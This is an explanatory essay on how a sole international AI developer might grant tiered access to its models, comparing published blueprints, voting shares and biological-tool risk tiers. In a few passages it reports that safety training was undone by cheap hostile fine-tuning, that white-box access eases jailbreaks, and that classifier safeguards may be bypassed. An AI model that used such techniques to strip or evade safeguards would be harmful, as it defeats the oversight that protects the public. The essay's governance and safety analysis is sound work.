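# Tiered access to the models of a sole international AI developer

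## What a sole developer is and what kinds of access it can grant

A sole developer is one international body that may train artificial intelligence above an agreed limit, while its member states ban such training everywhere else. The limit would most likely be an amount of computation, which outsiders can measure more easily than data or algorithms. No such body exists. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one version, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches another, an "Intelsat for AGI" modelled on an intergovernmental satellite organisation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do.)

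One argument for such a body is that a system could become dangerous during training, and only someone watching the run throughout could abort it. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore think it would be too late to inspect a model once it is finished, as many proposals for regulating AI would do. Competition makes this worse, since a developer with rivals close behind can't easily pause. Forethought's note argues that even a short monopoly would let the developer slow down and rule out some dangerous uses altogether, and would make the finished model easier to guard against theft.

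*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for an international body on the grounds that companies are less secure than states and lack sufficient means to prevent misuse, while a national project would leave other countries afraid of what its owner might do to them. Forethought favours an international project only tentatively. Its main hesitations include concentration of power, bureaucracy and bad decisions.

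Several better-known ideas sound similar but would let other developers keep operating. The "CERN for AI" that Brundage describes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* would pool the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian effort, but the definition doesn't include a ban on other efforts. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China to jointly back one leading laboratory. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI has expressed support for a US-led body with China as a member, but that body would oversee AI rather than develop it. Legislators have mostly considered prohibition, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on such bills in the United States and Britain.

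The ban on other developers makes access a pressing question. At present, a customer turned away by one AI company can try another or download a model. Downloadable models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If a sole developer turned away a customer such as a hospital, the hospital could not get the most advanced systems elsewhere, and its government would have promised not to build a substitute. Careless grants of access would also do more harm, because the developer's systems would be the most capable in existence.

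### The basic terms

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Once someone has a copy of the weights, nobody can withdraw it, just as with a film that is downloaded instead of streamed. *Inference* means running the trained model to get an answer or an action, as when someone pastes in a letter from the tax office and asks what it means.

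*API access* means using a model over a network while it stays on the developer's computers. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. For example, a railway's website might send passengers' questions to the model and display its replies. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that it drafts new ones in the firm's style.

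*White-box access* is the ability to inspect a model's internal workings as well as its outputs, whereas black-box access is limited to the outputs. A language model's internal workings include its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), its gradients (how far a result would shift if each weight changed slightly) and its logits (the raw scores it gives to each possible next word). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes full access to all of these in its Access Level 3, together with fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator chooses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box access, which lies between the two, as partial visibility, for instance of the model's written reasoning or of some activation patterns.

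### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) first developed a theory of how a developer can let people use a model without giving them the model itself. Until then, researchers had mostly debated which information about a model to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information and a tool, and that a developer can share the tool without the information. Laboratories that print DNA to order work in a similar way. The customer gets the sequence without using the machine directly, and the laboratory can screen each request.

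Withholding part of a release is a poor substitute for tiered access. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable as released, but anyone who found replacement code online could use it without restriction. No version of the release allowed the good uses while blocking the bad ones.

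Structured access therefore needs two kinds of controls. Controls on use govern who may use the system and for what. A developer who doesn't want a model giving medical diagnoses could remove medical material from its training data, or could simply vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the system or building another like it. Without them, anyone who holds the model can get around the controls on use by training the restrictions out.

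Both work best when the model stays in the cloud, on computers that the developer runs. The developer can then log requests, cap their number, set different rules for different kinds of user, change those rules and cut off people who break them. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI gave approved users access through an API, banned some uses such as spam, and judged sensitive uses case by case.

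A developer can also build controls into a copy that runs on the user's own machines. Shevlane lists licence keys, encrypted weights that need a secret key, and networks so sensitive that any change to the weights ruins their performance. He still thinks local control is difficult, partly because the developer cannot monitor what happens on those machines. *In-country hosting*, in which a member state runs the model on sealed machines that prevent it from copying the weights, would have the same difficulty.

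Shevlane also considers the objection that this concentrates power in the developer. He replies that giving everyone a copy lets them use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it. People get that say only if some wider system of government oversees the developer. A sole developer answerable to its member states would have at least the outline of such a system, which a private company lacks. But its users could not switch to another developer, so a badly run one would be harder to escape than any Shevlane had in mind.

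### The ladder from results to weights

A developer can divide access much more finely than "open" or "closed". *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks each decision into three parts. *Model aspects* are the pieces on offer, such as weights, code, training data or outputs. *Access styles* are what someone may do with a piece, such as sample from it, inspect it, fine-tune it or modify it. *Access groups* are the people who may get access, from the developer's own staff through governments and auditors to the general public. A complete decision specifies all three, as in "accredited auditors may inspect the activations". "Researchers get access" is incomplete because it leaves out the aspect and the style.

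An *access tier* is a class of users together with the models, functions and amount of use they are allowed. Some tiers would use *vetted access*, which users get after checks on their identity, purpose and security. Vetted access often comes with fewer *safeguards*, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that block or detect dangerous use. A member state's amount of use might be set by an *inference quota*, a reserved share of the developer's computing capacity. *Revocation* is the withdrawal of access from a user, a firm or a state.

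Laid out by how much the user receives, the main kinds of access look like this:

| Access | What the user gains | What the developer can no longer stop or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | Finished work that the developer has checked, such as a protein structure or a software patch | The spread of what it has released |
| Chat | Answers to the user's own questions | Answers already given |
| API | Automation, high volume, products built on the model | Use of outputs already collected in bulk, including to train an imitation |
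| Fine-tuning on the developer's computers | A version fitted to a language, a trade or a body of records | Harmful outputs from an altered version before anyone notices |
| White-box inspection | The means to study why the model behaves as it does | What the inspector has learned about its design |
| The weights | A private copy that works offline and that nobody can switch off | Any later use, alteration or copying |

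Results alone can be very useful, even though the people who receive them don't choose the question. When DeepMind first used AlphaFold 2 on the virus behind COVID-19, it gave biologists the predicted structures but no way to query the model. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific results to be the first output of their consortium too.

Chat and API access may involve the same model, but API access allows use on a larger scale and through intermediaries. Once a firm builds a product on the API, the developer may see the firm's requests without knowing who typed them. A determined customer can also collect enough answers to train a rival model. Shevlane suggests query quotas as one check against this copying.

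When a developer allows fine-tuning, users can change the model in ways it has not tested. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training through OpenAI's API with as few as ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20. The paper concludes that keeping weights private does not address the more fundamental weakness. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, accept that such attacks work on hosted models, but note that the host can detect them and withdraw the fine-tuned model. That seems right if the host is looking for attacks, though ten examples are easy to overlook. Fine-tuning also has considerable benefits for users. Kembery and colleagues mention people who work in languages that the original model handles poorly, who could lose much of the benefit if fine-tuning were banned.

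A developer can grant white-box access without handing over the model's weights. In one arrangement that Shevlane describes, the researcher submits an analysis program, and the developer runs it on the model and returns only the findings. Researchers may still learn about the model's workings, and the developer cannot take that knowledge back. Kembery and colleagues warn that such information, including the model's internal chains of reasoning, may make it easier to jailbreak the model (bypass its safeguards).

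Toh and Jain observe that once someone downloads a model's weights, the host can no longer monitor use of that copy, limit its rate, revoke access, repair the safeguards or retire the model, as it could with hosted access. The safeguards built into the model don't last long either. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that theft has much the same effect as release. Somebody could therefore gain the highest level of access without the developer's permission.

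The ladder is a simplification. Kembery and colleagues caution that the phrase "spectrum of access" wrongly suggests that usefulness and danger rise smoothly together. An auditor who may read activations but change nothing could well be less of a threat than a firm with fine-tuning rights, despite being a rung higher. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* reaches the preliminary conclusion that the risk of malicious use grows with access. How much it grows depends on the model. Even chat access to a very capable model may be more dangerous than access to the weights of a small teaching model.

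### What is being shared, and two tests for it

Access is only one of the things a sole developer could offer the world. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes sharing development resources (chips, data, skilled people, training methods) from sharing access to finished systems and sharing financial proceeds. Sharing resources such as computing centres is awkward under a sole developer, because members have agreed not to use them to train advanced models. Sharing proceeds raises few questions about misuse, because it doesn't require giving anyone access to a model. Tiered access concerns the sharing of finished systems, from use through a login up to possession of the weights, since the paper counts downloadable models as a form of access.

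Two tests apply to any tier. The first, the *control test*, is whether dangerous use stays preventable and reversible. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects reversibility with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that it is too late to undo a technology's effects by the time they become apparent. A developer can get around this if it can withdraw or narrow access, but doing so doesn't undo harm. If someone has already obtained working instructions for a pathogen, closing the account achieves almost nothing, and only prevention would have helped. With large-scale fraud, the damage builds up over weeks, so revoking access at the first signs could avert most of it.

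Toh and Jain put a version of the control test into symbols. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download anonymously). The most that a regulator should permit is

B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

where R is the expected risk, R_max the most risk the regulator will tolerate, C the system's capability, A its autonomy and D the stakes in the field where it works. K is the strength of the remaining controls, which falls as access broadens and rises with S, the safety the system has demonstrated. Toh and Jain supply no numbers, so this is a way of organising the judgement and doesn't replace it. It also leaves something out. A tier is acceptable whenever X ≤ B, and an X of zero always is.

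The *benefit test* is therefore whether a tier gives its users something they would notice losing. This matters for fairness, and also because states have to keep accepting the ban on building their own systems. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a country may do better by cutting its own AI investment and sharing in the benefits than by racing, provided it can believe the promise to share them. Token access is unlikely to persuade it. If a health ministry could lose the service for a month without any clinic complaining, the country has received little in return for what it gave up. But the more those clinics rely on the model, the more damage a threat to cut them off can do, and Dennis and colleagues list such coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing.

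## What published blueprints promise members, non-members and firms

A government that gives up the right to build advanced AI will want to know what it gets in return. Four published blueprints give a partial answer, though none is detailed enough for a health ministry to plan around. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would be the sole developer of advanced AI. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would be close to a sole developer, but its members could train large models of their own if the project approved and supervised the work.

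The other two blueprints are further from a sole developer. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western AI companies. It would begin as one of several developers, then absorb the others by getting priority access to advanced chips. The earlier *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them, without any ban on other developers.

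Forethought calls its note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Hausenloy and colleagues spend only about a page on how members would benefit. In the table, "blank" means the blueprint has no provision on that point.

| Who | Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Belfield: allied partnership | Ho and colleagues: Frontier AI Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
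| Member states | Checked scientific results, then a share of the gains from general systems. Amount of model use: blank | Profit, votes and the right to buy frontier chips. Model access beyond that of non-members: blank | A central API, or weights held by a licensed national body. The US gets the most | Safe technology, perhaps in return for accepting regulation |
| Other states | No advanced chips. Model access: blank | In good standing: restricted API access, some profit, trade in AI products. Otherwise nothing | Adversaries: evidence about safety, but no access. Poorer countries: left open | Fair prices for underserved societies. Whether they must join: blank |
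| Firms | Freedom to build narrow systems. Use of MAGIC's models: blank | Shares without votes, and development contracts for a few. Terms for business customers: blank | A licence to hold the weights, or the chance to build on the models | Partnerships with local businesses. Terms: blank |
| Researchers | Jobs inside for a vetted few. Model access for outsiders: blank | Blank | Blank | A head start for experts on emerging threats. Terms: blank |
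| The public | Blank | Shares without votes. Use of the models: blank | Use through the central API or a national licence-holder. Terms: blank | Blank |

The bottom two rows are the emptiest, probably because all four blueprints are mainly about relations between governments. A treaty could reasonably leave the details to the developer, but a state that signed such a treaty would give up its own advanced models without knowing whether its universities could use the shared ones.

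### What member states would receive

Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first scientific results to come from narrow systems built for particular problems, such as finding a cure for cancer. MAGIC would check that the results were safe to release and then give them to every member. Equal treatment is easy at this stage because results can be copied with almost no effort. If Kenya uses a new protein structure, there is no less of it for Norway. Equal treatment becomes harder when members want to run models, because a chip that is processing one country's queries can't process another's at the same moment.

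General-purpose systems would follow only if the consortium judged them safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues want the profits shared fairly if member states deploy such systems, but they don't explain whether a member would run the model itself or use it over a network, or how much use it could expect. They also want to cut the facility's sensitive systems off from outside networks, so MAGIC would presumably need a second, less isolated site to offer its finished models through an API.

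The plan comes closest to offering regular access in a footnote. In some versions, MAGIC would run a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that people could use remotely while its operators monitored how much they used and what for. That would help a country with few chips. However, the footnote doesn't mention access to MAGIC's own models, so users might only get to run the smaller ones they already had.

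Forethought is much more specific about what members get, but surprisingly little of it is access to AI. On top of everything that well-behaved non-members receive, a member would get profit in proportion to its investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips (Nvidia's H100 or better). A member would presumably have at least the API access that non-members have, but Forethought doesn't say whether it would also get stronger models, fewer safeguards or priority when capacity ran short. Forethought doesn't set inference quotas either, so two members with the same right to buy access could end up with very different amounts if one was rich and the other poor.

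The chips would be valuable for running smaller models that a member had trained itself, but the member could not use them to run the project's models unless the project also released the weights. Forethought proposes encrypting those weights and splitting them among the founding members.

Belfield gives the fullest account of how access might physically reach a country, and describes two routes. In the first, the partnership keeps the model and users in all participating countries reach it through one central API, which is better for security and makes misuse less likely. In the second, the partnership securely sends the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. That body can fine-tune the model for local purposes and sell API access at home. Running the model in several places could also cut delays and use computing capacity better.

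Belfield compares the second route to nuclear fuel. A central plant enriches uranium, power stations in many countries use it, and inspectors check that nobody diverts any. Inspectors would likewise check that licensed bodies don't copy the model or fine-tune it in ways that give it dangerous abilities. The comparison is useful but imperfect because model weights, unlike nuclear fuel, are not used up.

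With a central API, every request from a member's hospitals would depend on an operator that may well be abroad, while a licensed national body would give the member somebody at home to complain to. Members would be unequal under either arrangement. Belfield expects the United States to have the greatest access and the largest benefits, and offers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. That programme sorts its partners into three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft.

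*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a firmer promise, but its plan has no sole developer. It proposes that mid-sized countries pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together, and lists "guaranteed AI access" among the benefits. It warns that a country relying on American or Chinese models could lose its data to the supplier, or that the supplier could degrade the service or cut it off. Members would be safer because they would own a developer themselves. That remedy would be unavailable if there were only one developer, so its members would need a guarantee of access in the treaty itself, which neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI includes.

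### Who would decide which models to open

Since so much would depend on later decisions, votes could matter more to a member than the list of benefits. Only Forethought works out a voting system. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow shares in the project:

| Holder | Share of equity |
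|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other members, including firms, who buy in | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions would include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to give a private company the right to commercialise it. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

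Under these rules the United States could veto any deployment, because everyone else together has only 48% of the vote. Four other founders could also block a deployment by refusing to agree. All nine founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds they need, so they could open or withhold a model without any votes from the rest of the world.

There is a gap in the scheme. Firms may buy shares but may not vote, and Forethought doesn't explain how to count the votes attached to their shares. If firms bought the whole 23% and those votes simply disappeared, the American share would be

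52 / (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%

which is enough for a two-thirds majority without any partner. The founders' agreement would then be the only check left, and although Forethought's main proposal includes that requirement, the draft treaty attached to it does not. This looks like an oversight, but it would be an expensive one to sign.

Once a model is approved for deployment, someone still has to set its price, its permitted functions and the amount each country may buy. None of these is on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably settle them. A broad coalition might therefore agree to deploy a model, and the United States alone could then make it too expensive for most of the coalition to use.

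Belfield is blunter about American control. He thinks the United States would more likely make the decisions and consult its partners, because consensus or ordinary voting would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The partners would still have some influence because they could leave, taking their money, engineers and chip-making equipment. That threat would probably be strongest early on, because a departing country would find it much harder to build an alternative once the partnership had priority access to the best chips.

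### What states outside would receive

Forethought's proposal offers benefits to non-members in good standing, because a country with nothing to gain would have more reason to steal the weights or start a rival project. To qualify, a state must not have tried to train a model above the limit without permission, or launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it could buy API access to whatever models the project chose to open, and trade in products developed with AI. It would also get a share of the profits, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources.

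For a poor country, the non-member terms may be nearly as good as membership. Joining would add profit on an investment and the right to buy chips, but the country can't afford the investment or the chips. The weak point is the API access, which Forethought's summary describes as cheap and restricted. The draft treaty mentions only the ability to purchase it and sets no limit on the price. The restrictions aren't specified either.

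The reserved 10% of equity would give these countries little say. Half of it would be divided equally among them and half according to population. If 190 countries qualified, the equal half would give each of them less than 0.03% of the total equity, and a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. The supermajority that decides on deployment would also decide whether a country was in good standing, and any country that lost that status would be excluded from all AI-related trade.

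Hausenloy and colleagues take the opposite approach. They want an early, credible commitment that every nation can join, and would distribute the benefits among members, leaving very little for nations that stay out. Members would apply export controls on AI chips to non-signatories and to signatories that broke the rules. Scientific results spread easily and might be hard to keep from outsiders, but that failure would be fairly harmless.

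Belfield would exclude adversaries such as China because of the risk of espionage. The partnership might show them redacted safety evaluations to reassure them that it wasn't preparing a surprise, but this wouldn't help their hospitals. Belfield leaves open whether to share with the Global South, and sets out two possible grounds for doing so. One is fairness, since everybody bears some of the risk. The other is a bargain like the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that supply genetic resources share in the benefits. Poorer countries might similarly point to the training data they contribute, or to the harm that misuse on their territory could do to rich countries.

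Ho and colleagues are mainly concerned with poorer countries. They expect private developers to serve these countries badly, since a company's models may handle local languages poorly and its prices may be too high. The company may also refuse the deeper access that some socially useful applications need, because it fears being copied. The Frontier AI Collaborative would commission or build more suitable systems, price them fairly and help to pay for training and infrastructure. The proposal follows the example of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries.

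A sole developer would be better placed than the Collaborative to do some of this, because it could set its own prices and choose its own training data. It would still face the same difficulty afterwards. Ho and colleagues warn that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go much deeper than access. For example, a clinic without reliable electricity gains little from an API discount. They also doubt whether a body like the Collaborative would do more good than other kinds of development aid.

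Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, offering access as a reward for joining a system of AI regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the first purpose, since aid ought to go where people need it most, while a reward only works if the giver is prepared to withhold it. Systems general enough to be worth joining for may also be dangerous in the wrong hands, so they think the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

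### What is left for firms, researchers and the public

How much firms need from the developer depends on what they may still build themselves. For MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting training runs to 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would lower the limit as algorithms improved. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figures, so a firm could not legally train it under that limit. Forethought's Intelsat rules set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would let a firm train a model with about fifty times as much computation as GPT-4.

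Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC would leave most current AI development alone, and give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples. That is fair for narrow systems, but the limit would severely restrict general-purpose models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A software company that wanted a better model would have to get it from MAGIC, so the plan's lack of terms for business customers is a serious omission.

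Forethought treats firms mainly as contractors and investors. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the models, and very large companies could become members by buying shares. If a supermajority transferred the commercial rights to a contractor, other firms might have to buy access from a competitor. Belfield's licensed bodies raise a similar problem nationally, because a company that held its country's only copy of the weights would have considerable power over every domestic firm that needed them.

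MAGIC would choose scientists for their expertise, with some attention to national balance, and check them for security risks and conflicts of interest. These scientists would sign strict secrecy agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them, and could not work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's findings vetted before other researchers see them, including those from member states, because a method that makes a small, safe model more capable might also make a large one more dangerous. They expect outside scientists to work on AI safety but do not promise them any models to study.

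In a separate proposal for an international AI Safety Project, Ho and colleagues note that researchers can design tests for dangerous behaviour through an API. Those who study a model's internal mechanisms need the weights, but may not need those of the newest and most sensitive models. A sole developer could similarly give outsiders deeper access to its older models than to its latest.

The public barely appears in any of the blueprints. Individuals could buy shares in Intelsat for AGI, and Belfield mentions "users" in participating countries without specifying who they are. In the discussion of *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, one reader suggested that GUARD, the plan's proposed international laboratory, could gain industry's support by selling stock and API subscriptions. The plan's summary focuses on stopping dangerous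 development and building stable institutions, with the end of disease and extreme poverty as a longer-term hope.

### The objection to exempting one laboratory

Everything so far assumes that one laboratory should be allowed to do what the treaty bans elsewhere. Many people who support the ban think this defeats its purpose. Training is limited because nobody, including an international body, knows how to build a very powerful system safely, and a system that escaped human control would be about as dangerous whichever laboratory it came from.

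Critics can object that the exemption causes problems wherever the limit is set. If the limit is low enough for everyone to be confident that going somewhat past it is safe, states will want to do so for their own important projects and will resent the exemption. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, it isn't safe for the exempt laboratory to go past it. Governments may also find it easier to accept a rule with no exceptions than one under which somebody else builds something dangerous on their behalf.

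Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list a joint global project among the alternatives to their own plan and reject it. They say the only acceptable solution is to prevent superintelligence until the risks are under control, which they think could take decades. Their agreement would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP but leave existing, safe applications in use, so there would be no new frontier models to allocate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose some beneficial capabilities.

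The reply is that a laboratory without rivals can work slowly without being overtaken. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC first build versions of existing models that it can prove safe, before moving gradually to more capable ones. If it couldn't prove that a system was safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. The exemption might also weaken the first half of the dilemma, since a state that already receives the benefits has less reason to demand its own.

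This answers the worry about racing better than the worry about ignorance. Even a patient laboratory has to recognise danger, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence yet for the safer designs they hope to use. A lot therefore depends on MAGIC's standard of proof. If the standard were strict, MAGIC might stop almost at once, and the result would be close to the halt that Scher and colleagues want, with some narrow scientific work continuing. If MAGIC relaxed the standard, the objection would apply in full.

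The reply suits Intelsat for AGI less well, because that plan would speed up development. Forethought proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead that allowed pauses of even a few months. The plan does include real checks on development. Members would agree a safety policy by supermajority, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

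Promising access would make it harder to stop developing more powerful models. Governments that had given up their own development would press for the general-purpose systems they were expecting, and Intelsat's shareholders would want a return. MAGIC's plan to share scientific results first offers some protection against this pressure, because the consortium could keep providing new medicines and materials while it paused work on more powerful models.

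## Sorting capabilities into tiers and deciding when they move

The blueprints divide access mainly by country and by type of user. A sole developer would do better to start with what its model can do, because the same model can be harmless for one job and dangerous for another. A model that translates a hospital's leaflets into Tamil may also be able to find flaws in a bank's software. If the developer started with users, it would have to give the hospital the whole model or none of it. Patients would go without translated leaflets if it refused, and anyone with a hospital password could look for ways into the bank if it agreed.

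Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already sorts by capability. In June 2026 it released one model under two names: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of organisations. Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed about as well as Mythos. If the company had withheld the whole model, the public would have lost those other sessions too. But the 5% figure is an average across users. Anthropic launched Fable with a block on almost all biology, so a biologist would have found it much less useful than a programmer did.

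Some good uses are almost impossible to separate from bad ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. In such cases the developer has to look at who is asking and why. Sorting capabilities first minimizes those cases, so that users don't have to prove their identity for harmless tasks such as translating a leaflet.

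### From a test result to a tier

The developer would first test the model with its safeguards off, to find out what a user could do if the safeguards failed. The tests need to cover skills the developer didn't intend to create. Anthropic, for instance, asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and tests based only on the training goals would have missed it.

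Along with automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model, and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists to see whether the model could match human experts.

Next, the developer builds versions with and without safeguards, which can share the same underlying model. Anthropic runs Fable with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and send them to an older, weaker model. The classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers in bulk. The developer can remove one set and keep the others. In June, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists but keep the hacking ones, so that a vaccine laboratory would not also gain help with cyberattacks.

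The developer then needs to separately test how hard it is to get around the safeguarded version's classifiers before assigning each version and function to a tier. A useful entry would be specific, such as "anyone may use the model to find flaws in source code, but only vetted security teams may use it to write working attacks".

Finally, each entry needs a review date. A sole developer won't lose customers by blocking too many harmless requests, so a temporary restriction could easily last for years without anyone having to defend it.

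### Four risk levels for biological tools

The most worked-out method for matching a capability to a check on the user comes from biology. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, wrote theirs for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit organisation that also works on biological threats. It covers tools trained on biological data, and combines a tool's risk level with the way in which people reach it:

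| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

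Above the lowest level, API access reduces the check by one step, because the host can watch for odd use and keep the safeguards in place. Carter and Butchello add that an API lets in people who lack the computers or expertise to run the model themselves. A freely downloadable model can therefore be less accessible in practice than one offered through an API.

The checks build on one another. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user must also prove their identity more firmly, for example on a video call, and show that they belong to the scientific community, perhaps through publications. To show a specific project, the user needs documents such as a grant award, or a colleague who can confirm the plans.

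A developer sets the risk level by assessing how much the tool could help with a list of misuses, such as making a toxin more harmful or helping a pathogen evade detection. The level is higher if the developer used new experimental data instead of public data, or if the tool can produce designs unlike anything in nature or work across many kinds of organism.

Two of the examples show how widely access can differ. One tool learns from protein sequences and structures, and predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. It is at level 1, so a student can download it anonymously. The other learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and its makers have checked it against new laboratory data on how different variants behave. That puts it at level 4. A virologist who wants a copy must document a particular project and should have to agree not to share the tool. If she only wants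 to use it through an API, she doesn't need to document a project, but she must still prove who she is and why she needs it.

Carter and Butchello say there are no established best practices yet for assigning these levels, and they offer the checks as guidance. They also warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. That would be a serious problem for an international developer, since a scientist in a member state might fail the check because her university is not well known. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not just an automated check, to review each applicant's evidence.

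A sole developer would need to change the framework in two ways. The framework gives each tool one level, which suits specialised software. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and would end up at the level of its most dangerous one, so the developer should rate functions separately. The developer also couldn't rely much on the training data to set levels. Anthropic's models acquired their skill with viral shells without specific training for it, so the developer would have to test the skill itself to find the right level.

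Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those of companies that make DNA to order, which often want a biosafety officer's signature before they fill a dangerous order. Carter and Butchello justify the lighter checks on the grounds that software doesn't supply physical material, but they accept that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight. That exception may soon matter a good deal, because Anthropic has previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment directly.

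### Three tiers and a ceiling

Toh and Jain apply a similar idea to AI in general. The first tier of their proposal, MAIAM, is for learning and offers deliberately limited systems that people can use anonymously. The second is for research and business, and its identity checks become stricter as capability rises. The third is for the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations may use, with full records.

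Four things determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where it works, and a combined measure of its purpose and demonstrated safety. Each one points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest wins:

T = max{T_capability, T_autonomy, T_field, T_purpose and safety}

The rule is meant to stop developers from getting a dangerous system into a low tier by calling it educational. But it rates the system as a whole, so the problem of the hospital leaflets returns. Translating them needs little autonomy, carries modest stakes and has a harmless purpose, so the system might score 1 on those three measures. If the hospital uses a frontier model, though, the system scores 3 on capability and therefore 3 overall. The hospital would then need the same kind of vetting as a defence contractor.

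Fable would presumably be in the third tier too. Toh and Jain's autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can, for example, start sub-agents (further copies that work on parts of a task). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents. Anthropic sells access to anyone with a paid plan, but the public could not use the model under MAIAM.

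Which of them is right depends on the safeguards. If users can easily get round Fable's classifiers, then everyone who has Fable effectively has Mythos, and Toh and Jain are right to look at the whole system. If they can't, MAIAM gives up much harmless use for very little safety. A sole developer could keep the "highest wins" rule but apply it to each function separately, and only where the safeguards between functions had survived serious attack. Autonomy is particularly easy to separate, since the developer can offer the same model as a chatbot to one group and as a long-running agent to another.

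MAIAM also caps its tiers at C_max, the greatest capability that anyone should build or deploy. Toh and Jain take this limit from a separate report on the point at which people would lose control of AI, but they don't give it a value.

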